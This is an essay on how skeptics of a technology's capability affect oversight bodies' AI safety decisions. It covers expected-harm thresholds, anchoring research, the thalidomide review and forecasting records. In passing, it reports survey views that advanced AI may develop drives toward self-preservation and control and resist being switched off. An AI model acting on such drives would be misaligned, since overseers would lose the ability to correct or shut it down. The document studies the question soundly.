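# Doubters of a Technology's Power on Oversight Bodies, and Their Effect on AI Safety Decisions

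## What capability skeptics doubt, and what oversight bodies decide

Capability skepticism is doubt that a technology can do, or will soon do, what its makers or critics claim. It has practical consequences when the doubter sits on an oversight body, which is a board committee, regulator or official panel that can approve, delay, restrict or advise on a technology. Doubters sat on the committees that assessed the atomic bomb and the V-2 rocket during the Second World War, and they now take part in decisions about artificial intelligence (AI).

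Some people fear that a member who doubts AI's power will see little need to guard against it and will approve a system that turns out to be dangerous. Others think the same member keeps a committee sober when enthusiasts and alarmists both insist that everything is about to change. Either view could be right about a given member in a given case. It is harder to say when doubters lead a committee to underestimate risk and when they usefully slow a rush based on hype.

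### Four attitudes that look alike

Calm about AI can reflect any of at least four attitudes, which lead to different votes. Commentators often treat them as one.

Capability skepticism itself was on show in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that OpenAI's new model Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which AI matches people across nearly all mental work. The economist Basil Halperin disagreed. As Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported, Halperin found the models "astounding" but still short of AGI. He had asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify; it did the job, and he had to watch over it for three hours. (That is a fair complaint about GPT-5.6 and says little about Astra.)

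Risk skepticism is doubt that a technology will cause serious harm, however capable it is. Huang is a nearly pure example. About two weeks after announcing AGI, he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

Some skeptics are also confident that safety methods will work. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His comparison expresses trust in the standards rather than a belief that AI is harmless, since a jet built to no standard would kill people.

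Distrust of a company's claims is another kind of doubt, because it concerns the speaker. When Huang announced AGI, the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to do so. Someone can ask that and still believe the claim. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to AI safety work, gives an example from AI safety, where companies may disparage a competitor's safety methods to make their own the standard.

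One person can hold any mixture of these views. Huang believes in the capability but denies the risk, and says the people who warn of it must have "ulterior reasons". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In Seoul, LeCun gave two separate reasons for calm: current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and good standards would keep it safe anyway. If the first reason stops being true, his case depends entirely on the second.

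People who doubt a technology's capability can still worry about it. In Field's (2025) survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one respondent thought that neural networks would never produce AGI, but saw danger in their weakness and warned against using them where they do not belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle. People's views on capability and risk can also change over time. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner and now among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe, admits in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that before ChatGPT he did not expect AI of that level for decades.

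The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, show why the differences matter for policy. They split the case for existential risk into two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and they describe four ways that could happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a "technical plateau").
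- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy us.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

Among the reasons for a low estimate of risk, only the expectation of a technical plateau is capability skepticism. It also requires the least action, whereas people who rely on detection have to build the detectors and keep checking that they work. So two committee members might give the same low estimate and still vote differently on the monitoring budget.

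Cappelen and his co-authors criticize the view that AI capabilities will plateau. The usual arguments for it are that planning ability will not come from making language models bigger, or that human-written training data will run out. These look weak over the few thousand years the paper considers, but Cappelen and his co-authors concede that they may bear more on the next few decades. That concession matters a great deal to an oversight body, because a committee deciding whether to release a model this spring needs to know what that model can do this year. A doubter who is quite wrong about the next century can still be right about the release.

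### Halting, licensing and advising

Oversight bodies differ in what they can do about a doubt or a warning. A company's board committee can see a system before the public does and, if the board has given it the power, halt a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. But it depends on the company's staff for most of what it knows.

A regulator's strongest legal power is to require a license. A drug company in the United States cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the agency's inaction keeps the drug off the market. With frontier AI, governments have mostly intervened after release. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already out, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major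 Risks from AI* (2026). Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Shortly before the US directive, the median expert on the institute's panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

Advisory panels such as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology can make recommendations but cannot stop anything. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names the first 13 of up to 24 members, including Huang, the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The council exerts influence by choosing which subjects to take up and what to tell the president about them, so a member's doubts can matter a good deal even if the council never votes.

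### Two errors, and how hindsight miscounts them

Each of these bodies can make two kinds of error. It can miss a danger by allowing something harmful, or raise a false alarm by restricting something harmless. Bengio uses thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as an example of the harm companies can do when profit and safety conflict. The regulators who allowed it onto their markets missed a danger. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, held it back because the manufacturer's evidence did not satisfy her. She was also a skeptic, but she doubted the company's assurance that the drug was safe.

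False alarms leave less evidence, but some researchers do worry about them. When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked thousands of AI researchers for their greatest worry, one answered "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". Field begins his study by saying that skepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic and that undue alarm could lead to missed opportunities.

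Other things being equal, a capability skeptic makes an oversight body less likely to raise false alarms and more likely to miss real dangers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. Bengio thinks missing a danger is so much worse that nobody should dismiss the risks without very strong evidence. He would accept a later cure for cancer in return for better control of those risks. People who want to accelerate AI reply that delay means giving up enormous benefits.

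The record of past doubters ought to help here, but it is hard to read fairly. People who know how a story ended tend to remember the ending as more predictable than it was, a habit that psychologists call hindsight bias. A committee member who dismissed a weapon that later worked looks like a fool, even if the evidence at the time was poor. There is also a problem of selection. Suppose a panel hears 100 warnings over the years that some invention is about to become dangerous, and 5 of them are true. A member who dismisses all 100 is right 95 times. Historians write about the 5, and the 95 inventions that came to nothing drop out of memory along with the person who said they would. From the books, the doubter seems never to have been right. (The 5 misses may still have done more damage than 95 false alarms would have. That is a question of cost, and counting cannot settle it.)

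Hindsight can also favor doubters. If a warning leads people to take precautions and the harm never comes, the warning looks foolish. But when a regulator bans something harmless, no one sees it used without harm, so the false alarm may never come to light.

The remedy is to look for dismissals that proved right, so the historical cases in later sections include doubters who saw through inflated claims as well as doubters who missed a real weapon. Comparing these few chosen cases can show how the committees where doubt helped differed from those where it did harm. Estimating how often doubters err would require a random sample of committee decisions, which nobody has drawn.

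### Why AI experts disagree about the risk

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, so oversight bodies cannot get a settled view from them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. It is unclear how much thought went into these answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis.

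Some of the spread comes from different expectations about capability. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The same experts gave both estimates, so the gap comes from the assumption about capability.

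In one survey of experts, expecting less from AI was only weakly linked to fearing it less. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, but many who agreed with one statement did not agree with the other. The correlation between the two answers was 0.33, which means that one answer accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. Even that probably overstates the link, because the AGI statement combines a forecast (AGI is far off) with a judgment (it isn't worth worrying about). At least roughly a fifth of the sample must have thought the risks overstated but still worth researchers' concern, since 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic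 risks.

These experts were divided more clearly over what an AI is. Their answers formed two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool whose risks are overstated, future systems will have no goals of their own, and people can always turn them off. In the other, AI is an agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Respondents closer to the "tool" view knew less of the safety literature. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well. The better respondents knew it, the less they tended to agree that people can always turn AI off (a correlation of −0.30) or that the risks are overstated (−0.23).

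Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. His figures suggest that this applies to risk skepticism but much less to capability skepticism. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had no statistically significant relation to the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about. People who held that belief were, if anything, more familiar with Markov random fields, one of the harder machine-learning topics on his list. A briefing on the safety literature might therefore change the mind of a committee member who thinks AI is easy to switch off, but have no effect on one who doubts that AI will become very capable.

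None of this is strong evidence. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, and people may read the safety literature because they are already worried. Field also had respondents read a short, randomly assigned passage and measured their opinions before and after. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read.

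O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a far larger sample, 4,260 researchers, in the summer of 2024, well before the current models. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about misuse. Half of the sample thought AGI was inevitable, and about a quarter did not. Of these doubters, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of the believers. Existential risk and alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend) was the main worry of 1% of the doubters and 5% of the believers. The contrast is real but small in absolute terms, as nine in ten doubters named something other than hype.

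In the same survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than the others to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Replacing the doubters on an oversight body with believers may therefore not make it more careful.

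## How doubt changes a risk estimate and a decision

Whether a doubt about a technology changes an oversight body's decision depends on how bad the feared harm would be, how likely it is, and what guarding against it would require. Members can therefore disagree widely about the technology and still agree on what to do, and even a small disagreement can split their vote.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

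One way to compare a risk with the price of a precaution is to work out the expected harm, which is the average loss to expect from doing nothing:

expected harm = P(capability) × P(harm given capability) × size of harm

P(capability) is the probability that the technology can do the dangerous thing. P(harm given capability) is the probability that serious harm follows if it can. The size of the harm has to be in the same units as the loss from taking the precaution, whether dollars or lives.

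A body that takes the precaution pays its cost for certain. A body that does nothing usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a great deal, and the expected harm is the average of those outcomes. So the body should act when the expected harm is greater than the cost of the precaution. Rearranging gives the lowest P(capability) at which acting makes sense:

P(capability) > cost of precaution ÷ (P(harm given capability) × size of harm)

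Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the burden of the precaution, and there is a 2% chance of harm if the technology has the capability. The expected harm if it has the capability is then 2% of 1,000, or 20 times the burden, so the body should act once P(capability) passes 1 in 20, or 5%.

Members who put P(capability) at 10% and at 90% should therefore both vote for the precaution, while members at 4% and 6% should vote on opposite sides.

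The kind of skeptic on the body also matters. A capability skeptic gives a low figure for P(capability) in the formula and should respond to a good enough test. A risk skeptic such as Jensen Huang instead gives a low figure for P(harm given capability). If a risk skeptic puts that figure at 0.1% instead of 2%, the threshold rises to 100%, and no demonstration of what the technology can do should change that member's vote.

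Even a firm doubter should accept some precautions. If a precaution costs a tenth of a unit, the threshold falls to 0.5%, so a member who puts P(capability) at 1% should vote for it while still refusing the expensive measure.

The example assumes that the precaution prevents the harm completely. If it prevents only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 10%. The example also assumes that only the capability in question can cause the harm, which leaves out harm from systems too weak for the jobs people give them. And for a new technology, all the inputs are guesses. If the harm would be 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the threshold is 0.5%, so an argument about how bad the worst case is can matter as much as one about capability.

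### How far test results should move a doubter

Suppose a member starts by putting P(capability) at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and then sees test results that are each five times as likely if the technology has the capability as if it does not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the member multiplies the odds by 5 for each result. After one result the odds are 5 to 99, or 4.8%. After two they are 25 to 99, or about 20%.

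Another member also starts at 1% and accepts that each result favors the capability 5 to 1, but changes their estimate by only half as much, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Each result therefore multiplies this member's odds by the square root of 5, about 2.24, instead of by 5.

| Results favoring the capability | Member who updates fully | Member who moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
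| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 20.2% |

With the threshold at 5%, the full updater's estimate is just below it after one result, and that member votes for the precaution after two. The other member votes for it after three. The delay may do no harm if the tests are a week apart and the release is months away, but it matters more if the third result arrives after the release. At a risk of 20%, the expected harm is about 4 units, so skipping a precaution that costs 1 unit loses about 3 units on average.

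The delay is longer when the members start with a lower risk estimate. If both start at 0.1%, the full updater needs three results to pass the threshold and the other member needs five.

Only the second member is anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting estimate when new evidence arrives. The first member also began as a doubter, but 1% was a sensible starting estimate if about 1 in 100 similar claims had turned out to be true in the past.

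Many people make the opposite mistake and forget the starting rate. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated the probability that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. With no other information, they sensibly answered 70% and 30%. Then they read a short description of him as well-liked, capable and married, which had no bearing on his profession, and both groups answered 50%. An impressive but uninformative product demonstration could have the same effect on a committee, so a member would help by repeatedly asking how often such demonstrations have led to anything.

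It is hard to tell a reasonable doubter from an anchored one by a single estimate. After two results, the half-step member is at 4.8%, but so is someone who started at 0.2% and updated fully. A third result would separate them, raising the full updater to 20% and the half-step member only to 10%.

Even slow movement does not prove anchoring. A member who thinks the company picked an easy test may treat each result as favoring the capability only 2.24 to 1, which produces exactly the numbers in the half-step column. Or the member may give the second result little weight because the two tests share most of their questions. That can be good judgment, since Tversky and Kahneman point out that overlapping pieces of evidence make people more confident while adding less accuracy than independent ones would. The best check is to ask members before a test how far a given result would move them. A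 member who agrees beforehand that the result would count 5 to 1, and then moves half as far, has either anchored or needs to explain what changed.

Believers can also anchor on their first estimate. A member might start at 50% and see results that each count 5 to 1 against the capability. Full updating brings the estimate below 5% after two results, and the precaution can stop. A member who moves half as far on each result needs four results to get there, and until then keeps voting for a precaution that is no longer justified.

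### The evidence that people anchor

The half step is invented, but Tversky and Kahneman reported evidence that people do move their estimates too little. In one kind of experiment, people consider an urn of red and white balls, two-thirds of one color and one-third of the other, without knowing which color is the majority. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. If 20 draws produce 12 red balls and 8 white, the correct odds are 16 to 1. People's answers to such problems are usually far less extreme than the correct ones, a pattern psychologists call conservatism.

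In one of the experiments that made anchoring famous, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number from 0 to 100. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who had seen it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

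An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, and both fell far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

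Anchoring has held up well in later studies, at least when the anchor appears to carry information. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated part of a 1995 anchoring study with 36 groups of participants, most in the United States. They asked about the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born in the US each day. The anchor shifted answers in the expected direction on every question in every group. The average shifts ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

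But these anchors were true statements. People who learned that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed about 11,800 feet on average, and people who learned that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed about 34,500. Its actual height is about 29,000 feet. People could reasonably assume that someone who mentions 2,000 feet has a reason for choosing that number.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, puts the overall effect of anchoring at 0.83 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The evidence is weaker for plainly random anchors, like the numbers on the wheel, which have a smaller effect or none. In *On the Effect of Anchoring on Valuations* (2020), for example, a price for a bottle of wine generated by rolling dice had no effect on what people later said the wine was worth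 to them.

This is less reassuring for an oversight body, because the numbers that reach a committee come from a company's forecast, a critic's warning or last year's risk report, and are seldom random. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchoring was weaker when the anchor was less informative about the answer and stronger when it was more extreme. People who felt they knew more about the subject anchored less, and techniques meant to counter the bias reduced it. Incentives made little or no difference.

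Psychologists do not agree on why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too soon. If so, hurrying people should make anchoring worse. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was either half or twice the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 kilometers longer after the high figures than after the low ones, but the anchoring was not significantly stronger among people with a two-minute limit. Those people worked about twice as fast but did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens the test. Still, these studies give little reason to think that more time would stop a committee from anchoring.

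Experts anchor too, and the best evidence comes from research on legal decisions. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies of damages and prison sentences, covering 6,372 laypeople and 2,177 judges, lawyers and others with legal training. Seeing an anchor moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none, and decisions after high and low anchors differed by 0.91 standard deviations. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because they found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise affects how strongly people anchor.

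In some experiments, participants, including professional judges, set prison terms after hearing a prosecutor's demand. Their sentences moved toward the demand even when they knew it was random. In civil cases, mock jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more, although the evidence was the same. A company that tells a regulator its product is 99.9% safe, or a campaigner who opens by claiming a 50% chance of disaster, is in a similar position to that plaintiff.

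There is much less evidence about groups. *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment*, a paper on how medical educators decide which students may advance, draws on research showing that groups weaken some individual biases, strengthen others and reproduce the rest, with no consistent pattern. That research covers biases in general, so it is still unclear whether a committee anchors more or less than its members would alone.

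None of these experiments quite matches the case of a committee member who has doubted a technology for ten years. Most of them measure how far people's estimates shift toward a number that someone else gave them a minute earlier. The urn problems come closer because they ask people to revise a belief in light of evidence, but the participants have no career or reputation at stake. It is reasonable to expect some doubters to update too slowly. Estimating the size of the error on real AI questions requires forecasting records, which the next section examines.

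Anchoring can also distort an estimate before any test takes place, sometimes in the doubters' favor. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. Most preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to a bet on a single draw from a bag that was half red. Their estimates stayed too close to the 90%. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. This time they underestimated the odds because they stayed too close to the 10%.

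A new technology often resembles the seven draws in a row, because many separate things have to go right before it works. People who find each step likely will overestimate the chance of success, and a capability skeptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps will be closer to the truth. Accidents are more like the other bag. A complex system can fail if any one of its parts does, so people who find each part reliable will underestimate the chance of failure. A committee could therefore overestimate both the chance that a machine will work and the chance that it will not break.

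### How the default turns the same doubt into opposite votes

Under the expected-harm rule, the burden of proof doesn't matter, because the body just estimates the numbers and compares them. In practice, someone usually has to persuade the body, and if they fail, the technology goes ahead or waits, depending on the default.

A member of an oversight body might think that AI systems generally do less than people say. When a company applies for a license to sell a system that diagnoses cancer, the member is not convinced that it works and votes no. A month later, critics ask the body to hold back a chatbot that they believe could help someone make a biological weapon, and that will go on sale unless the body stops it. The member is not convinced that it could and votes no again. The same doubt has kept the diagnostic system off the market and let the chatbot onto it.

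The effect of capability skepticism depends on the default rule for release. Doubting a maker's claims blocks a product that needs approval, but doubting the product's power lets it through if release is allowed unless someone shows a danger. Frontier AI has mostly been under the second rule.

The standard of proof can make this effect much larger. In the worked example, the body should act once P(capability) passes 5%. Suppose its rules instead allow it to act only if the capability is more likely than not. The member who updates fully then needs three results instead of two, and the one who moves half as far needs six instead of three. Anchoring now delays the decision by three results instead of one.

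Critics could never meet a standard that required them to show that harm was more likely than not. Even if they proved the capability beyond doubt, the chance of harm would be only 2%, yet the expected harm would be 20 times the cost of the precaution. A member who applied that standard honestly could believe all the critics' evidence and still vote against the precaution.

Requiring approval can create a similar problem. If a company has to prove that its product is completely safe, a determined skeptic can hold up a good product forever.

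### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known case of a doubter using an approval requirement well. A West German company had sold the drug since 1957 as a sleeping pill, at first without a prescription, and women also took it for morning sickness. The American distributor, William S. Merrell, applied on September 12, 1960 to sell it in the United States (Warsh, 2018). The application included glowing reports from Europe, so the agency considered it routine and gave it to Kelsey, its newest medical officer.

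That was Kelsey, who had started on August 1. She said in recollections published by the FDA that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy first assignment. A chemist and a pharmacologist reviewed the application with her, and all three found problems with it. Merrell had sent in reports from about 30 doctors, but Kelsey considered many of them testimonials rather than scientific studies. The claims for the drug were "too glowing" for the evidence behind them. She asked for better studies.

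In early 1961, she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence. Some of his patients had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. A simple sleeping pill should not have done that, and the FDA asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, went to Europe and came back thinking that the problem was not very serious and might be due to poor diet.

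Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for most of a pregnancy. Merrell's only data on pregnancy came from a study of women who took the drug late in their pregnancies. In September 1961, the company brought its own investigators to a meeting to argue for approval, and some of them thought the agency was being obstructive. Their criticism stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data to answer. On November 30, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link to birth defects.

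Kelsey had not predicted the missing arms and legs, and she admitted that the news surprised her very much. She described the agency's objections as "really on theoretical grounds", since there was no evidence that the drug was safe. She also thought Merrell oversold the drug, but she never argued that it was too weak to matter. The people who wanted to approve it were the ones who thought it was mild. Animals could swallow large doses without ill effects (the pharmacologist noticed that they absorbed the drug poorly), and Merrell's supporters kept saying that nobody could commit suicide with it. A reviewer who doubted thalidomide's power to affect the body would have had good reason to approve it.

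Accounts differ about what the law required of Kelsey. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says she had to be able to prove the drug unsafe to refuse it. The FDA's biography of her says manufacturers had to provide evidence of safety before a drug could go on the market. Her own account supports the FDA's version, since she could hold up an application by calling it incomplete and listing what was missing. If she had needed proof of harm, she could hardly have stopped thalidomide in the fall of 1960, when all she had was poor studies.

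The default was less protective than it sounds, though. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the drug was approved automatically. Someone sent the reviewers a reminder on the 59th day, but Kelsey understood that an application had once gone through anyway. Although the burden of proof was on the company, a reviewer who was merely unsure had to write a letter with specific objections to keep the drug from going on sale.

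The approval requirement also did not cover trials. A company could give doctors an unapproved drug to test on people without first showing the FDA that this was safe, and thalidomide reached patients this way while Kelsey was blocking its sale. Merrell had named some 30 or 40 investigators. The FDA got the full list of more than 1,000 doctors only in April 1962, after Merrell had withdrawn its application. Merrell had told many of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA traced ten cases of severe limb defects to these supplies and at least seven more to thalidomide from overseas. Kelsey thought there might have been others.

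The gap even helped to hide the danger. A German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected thalidomide and wrote to American medical centers to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. Weicker believed thalidomide was on general sale in the United States and expected cases all over the country, so he took their absence as a sign that the drug was not to blame. His reasoning was sound, but he was wrong about how many Americans were taking the drug.

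Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide now looks obviously right, partly because the delay did little harm. Merrell lost two Christmas seasons, its best time of year for selling sedatives. Patients had other sleeping pills, though barbiturates were dangerous in overdose. Kelsey accepted that there was "a grain of truth" in the argument that thalidomide would save some people who attempted suicide, but she judged that this did not outweigh how much was still unknown about the drug. If thalidomide had been the only treatment for a fatal disease, the same gaps in the evidence would have made the decision much harder, because patients would have died during the wait.

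Congress soon changed the default for drug trials. The 1962 drug amendments and the 1963 regulations that followed required companies to explain to the FDA, before giving a drug to any person, why they thought it was safe to test. Doctors also had to get patients' consent, after an FDA survey showed that many of the women who took thalidomide had not known it was experimental.

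## How accurate doubters have been about AI

Forecasting tournaments provide the best record of how well people have predicted AI's progress. Participants give probabilities before the event and organizers score them afterward, which removes most of the hindsight bias that distorts historical cases. In the tournaments of the early 2020s, the people most skeptical about AI's progress were often superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. They are an imperfect stand-in for a skeptical board member because they have no product or past position to defend, and their reputation depends on changing their minds when they should.

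### Test scores rose faster than expected

In 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image-recognition systems resist tampering. After seeing the miss on MATH, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year. These were much closer, as were the crowd forecasts on the website Metaculus.

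The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was far broader, with 169 superforecasters and experts debating 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

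| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so one such surprise doesn't show that a forecast was mistaken. Four surprises are stronger evidence, but they all depended on how fast language models improved, so a single wrong assumption could have caused them all. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. Because the results are so closely related, the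 correct ratio is far lower, perhaps not much above the ratio for a single question.

Both groups misjudged how fast spending on training would grow. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected it to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the tournament's experts expected 6% to 20%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used 34% to 91%. People who expect budgets to stay nearly flat will naturally expect slow progress. But this can't explain why the experts did better on the tests, because their spending forecasts were nearly as low as the superforecasters'.

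### The same caution worked on other questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology because they were more cautious, though both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The superforecasters seem to have assumed that both climate technology and AI would advance more slowly than specialists thought, which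 helped them on hydrogen but misled them on language models. A board member who has spent a career correctly doubting energy startups may therefore doubt AI too much.

Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, were more accurate than the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change would have predicted AI test scores very poorly, so the trend line is the more serious alternative to the forecasters' judgment. A member who doubts that a rise in AI scores will continue should be able to name what will stop it. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend line.

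In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-run fears to trust, as the organizers had hoped it would. The superforecasters' poor record on math scores is therefore not evidence that they are wrong about extinction. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work together. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned experts put it at 20%. A few test scores could not resolve a disagreement that large even if they were directly relevant, and the participants looked for events before 2030 that might.

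One of the tournament's unresolved questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%.

### Forecasts since 2025

Enthusiasts have also made mistakes, but most were not overestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, where they predicted 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They were too high on a coding test, where they predicted 88% and the best score was 81%. They were too low by 20 points on a hacking test and by 13 points on a test of using a computer.

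In the same survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. So someone can doubt that AGI is close and still accurately predict what next year's model will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, which gives some idea of whether forecasters update too slowly. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average started lowest, at 7.18, and rose least, to 7.25.

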